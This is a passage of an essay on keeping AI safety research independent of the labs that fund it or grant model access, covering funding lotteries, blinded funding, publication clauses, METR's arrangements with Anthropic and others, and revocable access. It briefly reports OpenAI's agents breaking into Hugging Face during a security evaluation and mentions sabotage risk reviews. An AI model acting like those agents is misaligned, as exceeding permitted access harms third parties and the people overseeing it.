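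These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. Most of the change also seems to come from who applied rather than from the draw, since the Asian and Asian British share of applications rose too, from 13% to 19%. If a lottery can lead people who had assumed they would lose to apply, it might do the same for researchers who expect a lab-backed fund to reject critics, though the academy's figures don't cover that case.

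A German funder held a lottery before peer review, so reviewers read only the proposals that had been drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) estimates that this cost 68% less than ordinary review. Times Higher Education reported in *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025) that women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, though this figure again comes from comparing rounds before and after the change.

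A partial lottery would protect an AI safety fund much better against a lab's favouritism than against its blacklisting. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 grants, and the 60 who pass a threshold enter a draw. A selector who wants to please the lab can pass its favourite, but the favourite then has only a one-in-three chance of a grant. The same selector can exclude the lab's best-known critic entirely by marking the critic below the threshold. A low threshold would help, but then more weak proposals would win money.

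*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* points out that a proposal can win while a clearly better one loses, because the draw treats everything above the threshold as equal. This can happen even when the selectors are honest. But the draw doesn't favour any particular method, and random funding weakened the company's influence in Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulations.

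### The money blind

Robertson proposed the "money blind" for research on drugs and medical devices. In *The Money Blind* (2011), he argued that companies could keep paying for research on their own products if an intermediary, such as the US National Institutes of Health, stood between them and the scientists. His later article, *To Support Physician Decision-Making, Re-Evaluate Industry Funding Of Science* (2015), describes a simple version. Together, the two describe roughly this procedure.

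1. A company pays the intermediary to test a specific claim about its product.
2. The intermediary checks whether the company's conditions are reasonable or would bias the study.
3. The intermediary, not the company, picks the investigators.
4. The investigators design the most rigorous study they can and carry it out. They decide which patients to recruit, what dose to give, what to measure and which statistical tests to use.

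Checking the conditions matters because a company can bias a study through its budget alone. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. If the company pays for only 300 people to take it, there is a 74% chance that none of them will have liver failure and the drug will look safe. With 3,000 people, there is a 95% chance of at least one case. A lab could bias a safety study in the same way, by paying for too few queries to catch a rare failure.

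Robertson also describes a version in which a scientist takes an idea to the intermediary, which asks the company for money. The company decides whether to pay without knowing who the scientist is or how the study is designed. It therefore can't reject a study for including a comparison with a rival's drug, though it can still refuse to fund a topic it dislikes.

Blinding the scientists is harder, because anyone who tests a new heart drug can guess that its maker is paying. The intermediary also knows who is paying and what result the maker wants. Blind funding therefore depends mostly on the maker being unable to choose the scientists or reward them afterwards.

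Others had already suggested putting an independent body in charge of company-funded trials. Sheldon Krimsky, for instance, called in 2003 for a National Institute for Drug Testing. Robertson added a reason companies might agree. He, Kesselheim and other researchers found that doctors trusted a trial less when a company had paid for it. A company with a safe and effective drug loses sales to that distrust. Robertson argued in *WaPo on Industry Influence of Clinical Trials* (2012) that such a company may therefore gain by handing the trial to neutral investigators, who will probably confirm that the drug works. Doctors also gain, because a disclosure warns them not to rely too heavily on a study but doesn't tell them how much they can rely on it.

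If the companies with good drugs took part, readers could start to wonder about the ones that didn't. But the argument works only if doctors trust company-funded trials less, and the French and Dutch experiments on disclosure found no clear evidence that they do. A company whose readers already believe its trials has little to gain by taking part. Even a company with a good drug may prefer a trial it controls, since a neutral trial could show that a cheaper drug works just as well.

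Robertson suggested two ways to push companies to take part. Medical journals could refuse company-funded papers that had not gone through the blind, or the US government could make using it a condition of federal research money. AI safety has no equally obvious gatekeeper. Researchers publish many of their findings as blog posts, company reports and papers that no journal has reviewed, so a journal rule would miss many of them.

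### Blinded expert witnesses

Robertson had earlier proposed blinding for American lawsuits, where each side normally finds, prepares and pays its own expert. Experts tend to agree with whoever hired them. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012) cites a study of chest X-rays in asbestos cases. Radiologists hired by the plaintiffs' lawyers had found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a second group of reviewers found them 4.5% of the time. The study called the second group independent, but the study itself was done on behalf of defence lawyers.

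Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts* describes how a lawyer could avoid this. The lawyer tells an intermediary what kind of expert the case needs and supplies a file of the facts. The intermediary finds someone willing to testify for either side and passes on the file without revealing who the client is. The expert writes a report, and the lawyer then decides whether to use it. The intermediary's staff who choose experts work separately from those who deal with lawyers, a simple form of selector blinding.

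Robertson and Yokum tested whether jurors would find blinded experts more persuasive. They showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged malpractice trial in which two medical experts testified. They randomly varied whether the plaintiff's expert, the defendant's expert or neither was blinded. They also varied whether the judge explained blinding.

When neither expert was blinded, 46% of the jurors found the doctor negligent. Using a blinded expert doubled a side's odds of a favourable verdict. From the 46% baseline, that would mean about 63% finding negligence if the plaintiff had the blinded expert and about 30% if the defendant did. The blinded expert also changed the damages jurors awarded by more than $100,000. Robertson and Yokum concluded that blinding could benefit a litigant even without special instructions from the judge.

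In a later set of studies, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses*, mock jurors deliberated together and again considered blinded experts more credible. In a criminal case, however, a blinded expert helped only the defence.

The experiment is better evidence about trust than about accuracy. The expert in the video was an actor following a script, so the experiment couldn't test whether blinding makes experts more accurate. It does support Robertson's claim that a party with a good case has a selfish reason to accept blinding.

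The procedure also lets a lawyer withhold an unfavourable report and hire an ordinary expert, generally without the other side ever learning of it. The intermediary limits this by certifying that the lawyer consulted only one blinded expert, so lawyers can't keep trying experts until one agrees. But jurors still hear only from blinded experts who helped the client. A lab that could withhold an unfavourable blind study of its model would gain unearned credibility, just as it would by withholding a failed test.

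### Guessing who paid

Recipient blinding works only if the recipient can't guess who paid for the grant. Suppose a fund takes money from several providers, pays each grant from one provider's money and keeps the match secret. A recipient who knows each provider's share does best by always guessing the largest provider. That guess is right one time in three if three labs give equally, and seven times in ten if one lab gives 70%. If the grant is credits for one lab's models, the recipient always knows which lab provided it.

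Besides whether a researcher can guess her funder, it matters whether the possible funders want the same thing. In a lawsuit the two possible clients want opposite opinions, so a blinded expert who leans towards one side is as likely to annoy the client as to please them. AI labs, however, often want the same thing. Suppose Petra is considering two papers, one showing that Lab A's model deceives users more than its rivals do, and another showing that all chatbots make lonely people lonelier. The table gives the chance that each paper would embarrass whoever paid her.

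| Source of the grants | Best guess is right | Paper on Lab A embarrasses the payer | Paper on all chatbots embarrasses the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, including Lab A, give a third each | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Lab A gives 70% and two other labs give 15% each | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| A foundation gives half, and three labs, including Lab A, give a sixth each | 50% | 17% | 50% |
| Credits for Lab A's models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

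Adding more labs to the pool protects only the paper on Lab A. The other paper needs funders who don't sell chatbots.

Donors' shares of funding are often lopsided. Coefficient Giving supplied about 74% of the cash donated to MATS in 2025, so a MATS researcher whose stipend came from one unnamed donor that year could have guessed Coefficient Giving with about a three-in-four chance of being right. A researcher may want to please Coefficient Giving even though it doesn't sell AI models.

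### Public lists and small fields

Provider blinding tends to end when a fund announces its grants. A lab that did not know who had applied can then read the list of winners before deciding whether to give again. The fund could keep the list secret, but outsiders need it to check whether the selectors favoured their friends. It is safer to publish the list and have providers commit their money several years in advance.

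Hiding names is also difficult in a small field. If only a handful of groups use a particular method to study a network's internals, a reviewer who knows the field will recognise who wrote a proposal from its method and the earlier work it builds on. The Alignment Project's process would have made anonymity impossible, since AISI's staff helped applicants improve their proposals. That help probably led to better projects. A fund that wanted anonymous selection would have to stop offering such help, or offer it only after choosing the winners.

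Access to models is harder to blind than money. A lab that opens an account for Petra knows who she is and may be able to read her prompts. An intermediary could hold the account and let her work through it, which would hide her name but not her experiments. If the model is unreleased, the lab has a legitimate reason to ask who will use it.

### Telling the readers but not the researcher

Recipient blinding, which hides the funder's identity from the researcher, conflicts with disclosure. A researcher who doesn't know who funded her can't tell her readers, so they can't take the funder's interests into account. She also gets no choice about whether to take that funder's money, just as many of FrontierMath's mathematicians never got to choose whether to work for OpenAI. A blind fund could give applicants this choice by listing every possible funder and letting them rule out any they object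 to, although each exclusion makes the real funder easier to guess.

One reply is that the fund can resolve the conflict by keeping Petra blind while she works and naming the funder when she publishes. There is a precedent in blinded experts, who write their opinions before they learn who the client is, so learning this can't change the report. Petra could submit her final text to the intermediary, which would then add the funder's name and a note saying that she hadn't known it. If readers resemble the mock jurors, they would trust her more for that.

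This works well for a single study with a clear end, but less well over a research career. Once Petra's first paper comes out, she knows who paid for it, and if the same lab usually funds her, she can guess who is paying for the second. Drawing a new payer at random for each grant would solve this when the shares are equal, since knowing who paid for the last grant wouldn't help her guess who is paying for the next. The lab also learns her name at publication and can hold the paper against her if she later applies to it directly for a grant or a job.

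Timing doesn't help if the topic reveals who paid, as credits for one company's models do. Robertson himself also warns that blinding may remove the bias but not the public's suspicion. A newspaper could accurately report that a lab paid for a favourable study of its own product, and many readers would not read far enough to learn how the fund kept the lab separate from the study.

It is unclear whether any AI safety fund has tried to hide providers and recipients from each other. The two best-known pooled funds, the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund, have not done so. Both publicly name their backers and recipients, and the Alignment Project's rules let its backers read and score applications. AISI could introduce a modest form of provider blinding by withdrawing that right and keeping applicants' names from the backers until it has made the awards. OpenAI would have little reason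 to object, since it says it had no influence on the selection.

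## Publication guarantees

Blind allocation can stop a lab from choosing or rejecting Petra, but it won't stop the lab from blocking her paper if she has signed a contract that allows it. A publication guarantee is an enforceable right to publish findings without the provider's approval, subject only to stated limits. Petra has to read the whole contract to find out whether she has one, because a later clause about something else can undo a promise that she may publish.

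### The clauses of a research agreement

Suppose the lab that offers Petra early access to its model sends her an agreement. Eight parts of it affect what the public will learn.

1. The right to publish. Petra may publish "the results of the completed study". The word "completed" matters, because it gives her no clear right to publish anything if the study ends early.

2. Advance notice. She must send the lab her draft 30 days before she publishes. The lab can use the time to point out mistakes and prepare a reply. This does little harm as long as she may publish on day 31 whether or not the lab has answered.

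3. Review for confidential matter. The lab may remove confidential information from the draft. If that means a short list of things, such as the model's size and the date of its release, Petra can write around them. If it means everything non-public that she learns through her access, it includes her own results, since nobody else knows them until she publishes.

4. Approval. If the lab must approve the paper, she has no guarantee at all. An approval right can also sit somewhere unexpected, such as a clause about using the lab's name, because she can hardly publish a study of a model without naming it.

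5. Ownership of data. If the lab owns the prompts, answers and logs, Petra may be free to publish her conclusions but unable to show anyone the evidence for them.

6. Termination. The lab may end the study with 15 days' notice and no reason. A lab needs a way to stop a researcher who leaks its model, but it could list such reasons in the contract.

7. Non-disparagement. Petra promises not to damage the lab's reputation. A promise like this usually covers true statements as well as false ones, so it could forbid exactly the findings that matter most. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign one or risk losing their vested equity, a practice OpenAI then gave up. Those were employment contracts, but the same words would do more damage in a research agreement.

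8. Naming the funder. The lab may forbid Petra to mention its support, as OpenAI for a time forbade Epoch AI to do publicly, or it may dictate the wording. The clause should also cover the reverse case, in which the lab wants to use Petra's name in its advertising.

Clauses 1, 2, 5 and 6 can together work as a veto, though none of them looks like one. Petra sends her draft on 1 March. The lab dislikes it, and on 3 March it gives notice that it is ending the study. On 18 March, almost two weeks before the 30 days are up, she has to stop work and return the lab's data. Because she never completed the study, she has no right to publish it, even though the lab has not rejected any part of her draft.

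To prevent this, Petra should have the right to publish whatever she found before the study ended, and she should be able to keep a copy of the data that supports it.

### Coca-Cola's agreements with universities

Companies have signed agreements with similar combinations of clauses. In *Always read the small print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) examined five that Coca-Cola made with public universities in the United States and Canada. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which Ruskin co-directs, had sent 129 freedom-of-information requests to public bodies in five countries and received 87,013 pages. Steele and colleagues checked the agreements against Coca-Cola's public assurances that the scientists it funded had full control of their studies and that it had no right to prevent publication.

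The agreement most like Petra's is a 2012 one between Coca-Cola and Louisiana State University's Pennington Biomedical Research Center, which ran a trial of what people drink while they exercise in the heat. Until the centre delivered its final report, it could publish only in a peer-reviewed journal and only if both parties approved in writing. Under the same clause, Coca-Cola would review and comment on the content but not approve it. Coca-Cola could also end the trial early without giving a reason, and the centre would then have to stop work and hand over everything, including unfinished work. So if early results looked bad, the company could end the trial while publication still needed its written approval, and take the data.

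Coca-Cola had a milder agreement with a foundation that accepts funds for the University of South Carolina, for a study of diet, exercise and weight. The company's comments did not bind the researchers, and it could delay a paper by no more than 120 days to file a patent or protect its proprietary interests. It could also redact confidential information, defined to include technical and business information about its products, marketing plans and public relations plans. A paper on body weight could easily leave these out. However, the definition also included the study's plan, or protocol. On a strict reading, Coca-Cola could have removed much of the methods section, which other scientists would need to judge the results.

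The emails also show that a researcher can negotiate. Coca-Cola's draft agreement for a grant to the University of Toronto gave the company the right to approve or reject any communication that discussed the grant or mentioned the company's name. The recipient, John Sievenpiper, objected that this was "very restrictive" for a supposedly unrestricted grant, and Coca-Cola settled for requiring both sides to consult in good faith. Sievenpiper already had a relationship with the company, though, and a junior researcher might not have won the same concession.

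Readers of the resulting papers would not have learned about these terms. One paper from the South Carolina study acknowledged an "unrestricted research grant" from Coca-Cola, but the university's director of sponsored awards had written in an email that the studies were not unrestricted. He described the terms as typical of industry research, giving Coca-Cola a "substantial say" in how the work was done but not barring publication. Another clause that Steele and colleagues quote allowed releases and reports to mention Coca-Cola's funding only if the company asked.

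Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used any of these powers to bury a result. The company dropped one programme at South Carolina after several months of silence, but nothing in the emails connects this with the findings. Five agreements are a small sample, and some public bodies redacted their documents or did not answer, so the worst contracts may be missing. U.S. Right to Know opposes the industry it investigates, but it has put the agreements online for anyone to check.

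According to Nutrition Insight's *Suppressing science?*, Coca-Cola replied that the documents concerned research carried out before 2016, when it formally adopted its principles for funded research. The reply is less convincing because the company's website had applied the same assurances to research it had funded since 2010.

A funder's power to end a study at any time can affect the research even if the funder never uses it. A scientist who knows about that power has a reason to keep the funder happy, and if she decides not to write a sentence for that reason, there would be no email showing it.

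### Publication terms in drug trials

Medicine has larger samples. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, read the protocols of 647 randomised trials with industry involvement, approved by six ethics committees between 2000 and 2003. Of the 432 trials whose publication terms the researchers could see, 393 (91%) allowed the company to review or reject manuscripts, and the other 39 placed no constraint on publication.

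The 91% includes both companies that could only read a draft and companies that could block it. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) used narrower categories in *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials*, a study of 44 protocols from Copenhagen in the mid-1990s. In half of the protocols, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both.

Few readers of the trials could have known about the publication agreements. The investigators in Kasenda's sample published 268 of the 432 trials, and 197 of those papers (74%) did not mention the agreement. Statements in 25 papers suggested that the investigators had been free to publish as they liked, but 18 of the corresponding protocols contained restrictions. None of the published papers in the Copenhagen sample mentioned a constraint.

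These studies establish that authors' accounts of their freedom are unreliable. Steele and colleagues therefore propose that journals make authors attach the funding agreement to the paper. This would take almost no effort, and it would have corrected those 18 misleading statements. The studies can't show how many trials went unpublished because a company objected. Trials also go unpublished because too few patients enrol or the authors lose interest, and a protocol may differ from the contract the parties finally signed.

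### METR's terms with the labs

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, had no right to share the findings of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude with anyone outside the labs. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes this work as informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and METR asked people not to call it an audit. Under some later arrangements, METR could publish, but only after the company had reviewed and approved the report.

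METR obtained better terms for the exercise it ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

Each company could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the use of that information. METR gave every company a private report before asking for that approval, so a company could read what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

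Readers of the public report can see that four companies finished the exercise, but not whether a fifth withdrew after getting the worst private report. METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn for any reason.

METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It concluded that the companies had removed nothing important apart from the cases it noted. It also admitted that this judgment was subjective, and that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

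METR depends on good working relationships with the labs, and it said that this affected the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions such as which redactions to contest. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Any careful author drops weak and irrelevant claims, so the omissions may have improved the report. However, METR might have been less strict with a weak claim that was flattering. Its decision not to compare the four companies probably hurt readers more than the omissions did, since a customer or regulator would want to know which company has the worst safeguards. No publication clause could have prevented this, because METR had the right to publish both the omitted claims and the comparisons and chose not to.

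In its confidentiality policy, METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when they comment on labs in conversation, and to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to some capability. The rule is reasonable because someone who has seen unreleased models can give something away just by sounding confident. Unlike a non-disparagement clause, it applies to praise as much as criticism, was written by METR itself, and exempts official communications.

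### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. The evaluator's main problem is that the company can quietly fix whatever the evaluator criticises, so readers see criticism of faults that are no longer in the report.

METR dealt with this by publishing two versions of its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One covers the original text of 11 February 2026 and the other the revised text of 3 March. METR recommended that people read the review of the original. Anthropic had shown METR the unredacted report. METR (2026) counted five passages missing from the public version, and said that Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions.

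In May, METR used the same method for a harsher review, of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could dangerously automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. It said that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that offered little evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. An approval clause would have let Anthropic block these criticisms.

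An evaluator who reads both the public and private versions of a report can also spot misleading differences between them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

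The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would probably have taken it to mean that two was some way off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### An assessment with most of the evidence missing

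The same day, 5 November 2026, METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had promised in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also said it couldn't make everything public because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

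METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR freely published its main conclusion, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

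METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite unsure how to read it.

Anthropic did not suppress bad news here, since the published conclusion was alarming. But because of the redactions, outsiders cannot tell whether METR got it right. One honest reader might be enough if the evidence were simple, but when it is ambiguous, other experts could find an explanation that METR missed, and the real acceleration could be lower or higher than METR thinks.

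Ajeya Cotra of METR made a general version of this argument in her own name before the assessment came out, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She doubts that outsiders can "audit" the risk of losing control of AI the way accountants audit a company. Researchers have no settled method for measuring that risk, and companies don't make standardised claims about it that someone could confirm or refute. She argues that nobody can develop safety standards if everyone must rely on opaque judgment. By that reasoning, METR's access and honesty can't fully replace the missing evidence.

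The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more forgiving of the redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that he would have liked fewer but accepted them if the report could not have been released without them. He still thought the US Congress should see the full version, and supported another writer's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to request the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that the material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the refusal made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

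Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted commercial sensitivity as a reason not to publish the material, but not as a reason to refuse to show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced his concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

White's reason has some merit. If the redacted pages explain how Anthropic made its research faster, publishing them could help every other lab do the same, a bad outcome for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast. However, the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. The reason also applies to nearly the whole subject, because the most informative evidence about what speeds up AI research will usually be the evidence that would most help a rival.

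### What a guarantee needs when some secrecy is justified

A sensible guarantee wouldn't let Petra publish everything. She might discover a prompt that gets the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, or see users' private conversations with the model. Her agreement therefore needs limits, but the lab shouldn't be able to use them to suppress a result because it is embarrassing. An adequate agreement might contain these terms.

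1. Petra may publish whatever she finds, including the results of an unfinished study, and may keep the data that supports it. This right survives if the lab ends the agreement.
2. The lab has 30 days to correct errors and request redactions. If it misses the deadline, she may publish.
3. The lab may redact only information on an agreed list, such as personal data, details that would help an attacker, and training methods. It has to give the ground for each redaction.
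4. Petra may publish the number of redactions, the ground for each and a general description of what is missing.
5. She may state whether her conclusions depend on the missing material, and the lab may not edit that statement.
6. If the two sides disagree about a redaction, a person they named at the start reads the material and decides.
7. Both sides announce the study when it begins. If either withdraws, Petra may say who did and when.

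The list of grounds protects Petra only if it is narrower than the subject of her study. "Training methods" would be a reasonable ground in her case, because she is testing how the model behaves when it thinks someone is grading it and can report this without explaining how the lab trained it. In METR's study of research acceleration, the lab could use the same ground to remove most of the paper. The two sides should identify this problem before they start, and could agree, for instance, that the evaluator may publish rounded figures or an index instead of the raw numbers.

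A description of what was redacted is more useful than a count of redactions, which is easy to check but doesn't mean much by itself. The five passages Anthropic removed from its sabotage report could be trivial or serious. A description such as "three test scores for unreleased models" lets readers know what kind of information is missing without revealing the scores. When even the description would reveal a secret, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions, readers need the evaluator to state whether the missing information matters.

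That statement is much more reliable if the evaluator has seen the full text. METR could compare Anthropic's unredacted text with the public version, as it had also done for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An evaluator who received only the redacted version could honestly report that nothing important seemed to be missing, yet be wrong. Even with full access, the statement depends on the judgment of an evaluator who may want to work with the company again.

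This is the best argument for bringing in another reader, such as the person named in the sixth term or a parliamentary committee like Byrne's. That reader would only have to publish whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An MP would probably need technical help to judge that, and every additional reader makes a leak slightly more likely. But Anthropic has already shown the material to METR, so it evidently accepts some risk of a leak.

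Publication deadlines matter more for research on AI models than for research on soft drinks. METR's *Updates* lists its review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A 120-day delay, which Coca-Cola's South Carolina agreement allowed, would have taken up more than half the time between them. Petra's finding about a model would come out when many people had already started thinking about its successor. A lab may have good reason to delay the details of a security flaw until it has fixed it, but it can usually let her publish the rest.

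Announcing the study at the start makes a withdrawal visible. Steele and colleagues similarly suggest that industry funders publish complete lists of the studies they have terminated. In METR's exercise, the organisers could have named every participant before anyone saw a private report. A company that left would then have had to explain why, or at least face speculation about its reasons.

METR had a reason not to insist on this. It was trying something new, and it considered its relationships with the companies when it offered the silent exit. If only two of the four companies would have agreed to a public exit, the public might have learned less overall. That argument is stronger for a pilot than for an established process, since companies that have been through it once know roughly what to expect. METR said the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments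 should have clearer standards for disclosure.

Someone also has to be able to enforce the guarantee. Petra has two people and no lawyer, and suing the lab would take longer than the study did. She would do better if her university signed the agreement and promised to defend her, or if the agreement let her publish first and made the lab prove any claim afterwards that she had broken it.

### Studies that never begin

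A publication guarantee gives a researcher rights over findings, so it doesn't help with a study that was never carried out. When Anthropic declined to submit a new model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, there was no draft to protect or redactions to count. A guarantee also doesn't help when a lab turns down a proposal, or when a researcher never writes one because she expects it to be rejected.

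A strong guarantee could even make this problem worse. A lab that gives up its veto over papers has more reason to be careful about supporting risky projects, because it can't block publication if they turn out badly.

Suppose ten researchers each ask the same lab for access, and four of their studies would produce results the lab dislikes. If the lab can veto publication, it accepts all ten studies and blocks four papers, so the public reads six. If it has given up the veto but can predict perfectly which results it will dislike, it rejects those four studies at the start, and the public reads the same six papers.

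Real labs can't predict that well. If the lab spots only two of the four unwelcome studies in advance, eight papers come out, including two that it would have blocked. The two researchers it rejected also find out early, before they have spent a year on work they can't publish, and can look for another provider. So the guarantee still helps, but less than you would expect from counting vetoed papers. It helps least when the likely result is obvious from the proposal, as with a plan to measure whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier.

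A published list of the requests a lab declines would let outsiders notice if the lab regularly accepted studies of deception and refused studies of loneliness. But the list would leave out researchers who never applied, and it would not oblige the lab to give anyone access.

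## Access and compute that can be withdrawn

If a lab cancels a researcher's grant, a foundation can replace the money, but it cannot replace access to an unreleased model, because only the developer has the model. A lab therefore has more power over a researcher who needs access to its model than over one who needs the same value in cash.

A lab can revoke most such access without closing an account. It can let the access expire, cut the number of queries, add a filter that blocks the prompts a study needs, or retire the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety testers often need continual access to a model that stays the same. A developer that updates its model for ordinary business reasons can end a study it didn't know existed.

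### Influence without a threat

Suppose Petra has finished one study and plans four more on the same lab's model. She puts the chance that the lab will end her access at 5%, or 15% if her paper includes a harsh paragraph about the lab's safety claims. The extra 10 percentage points of risk, applied to four studies, give an expected loss of 0.4 of a study. If she needed only money from the lab, and had an 80% chance of finding another funder, the expected loss would be 0.08 of a study. She might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one. The lab hasn't said anything to her, and her 15% estimate may be completely wrong.

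Longpre and colleagues describe this kind of caution among people who test AI systems. Some chose milder attacks than they could have, or worked with text rather than more provocative images. Some shared their findings only with friends. Many waited for others to go first, then copied whatever companies hadn't punished. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, and it leaves out anyone the risk deterred entirely, so it can't show how common the caution is.

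The fear had some basis. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, though they withheld most details to protect the people involved. In the case they could name, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation.

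Social media researchers face the same pressure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that many use both a platform's official data feed and "scraping" (collecting public pages automatically), and may hesitate to publish results based on scraped data for fear of losing the feed. X told some researchers to delete the data they already had or pay $42,000 a month.

Access conditions can also skew a study even when researchers aren't afraid of losing access. Platforms typically require researchers to delete from their data any post the platform has since removed. This protects users' privacy, but it also strips out much of the worst material, so the study will underestimate how much harmful content there was.

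### What METR would lose

METR has cut most of its financial ties to the labs, which makes it a good test of whether access alone creates dependence. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples were free access to models and donations from individual lab employees, which METR was then willing to take within limits. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies but still uses the companies' free tokens and access.

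A theft in March 2026 gives a rare clue to what the tokens are worth. According to METR (2026), an attacker stole a key to one developer's public models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and partly because the developer had donated the credits and so didn't send a bill. A year at that rate would cost about $10 million. METR doesn't publish its own consumption, which could be well above or below the thief's. It reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. Paying for tokens would be a significant expense for METR, but donors could probably cover it.

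METR separates keys to public models from more sensitive access, which includes unreleased models, models without their usual safeguards, and the hidden reasoning that companies don't show to customers. It puts facts about training methods, release dates and internal incidents in an even more sensitive category, and neither category is for sale.

If every lab withdrew its support, METR could still measure how long a task the public models can complete, which is its best-known research. Without that support, it could not have produced its report on how four companies use AI internally, or compared Anthropic's public risk reports with the private versions. METR could therefore survive without the labs' goodwill, but it would have to stop its work on internal models.

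Having several labs as partners doesn't help much, because access to Google's models can't replace access to OpenAI's. METR's fame probably helps more, because journalists would notice if a lab dropped METR the week after a bad review, and the lab would look as if it had something to hide. Petra isn't well known, so a lab could drop Petra without anyone noticing.

The record so far suggests that METR has not simply given its approval in exchange for access. After METR (2026) harshly reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in May, Anthropic still gave METR internal data for another study that autumn. But Anthropic is only one company, and it may value outside criticism more than a lab that has never offered METR access.

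There is clearer evidence of influence over what METR examines. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's pre-release tests of whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI provided guidelines on which recommendations would be in scope and had to approve the published account (METR, 2025). OpenAI therefore set the scope, though a narrow one may have been sensible for advice it needed before a release. METR disclosed the arrangement in a note about its independence at the top of the post.

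After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal security evaluation in 2026, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research study the incident. They worked over six days and published a 91-page report, though Platformer noted that OpenAI wasn't required to make this level of detail public. METR evidently doesn't think voluntary access is enough either. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* had called for formal access commitments years earlier, when METR had none. After the report, METR asked AI companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of serious incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

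### The 2020 election studies

The best-documented case of dependence on access began in 2020, when Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* describes the access as "no-strings-attached" and says the academics could publish whatever they found.

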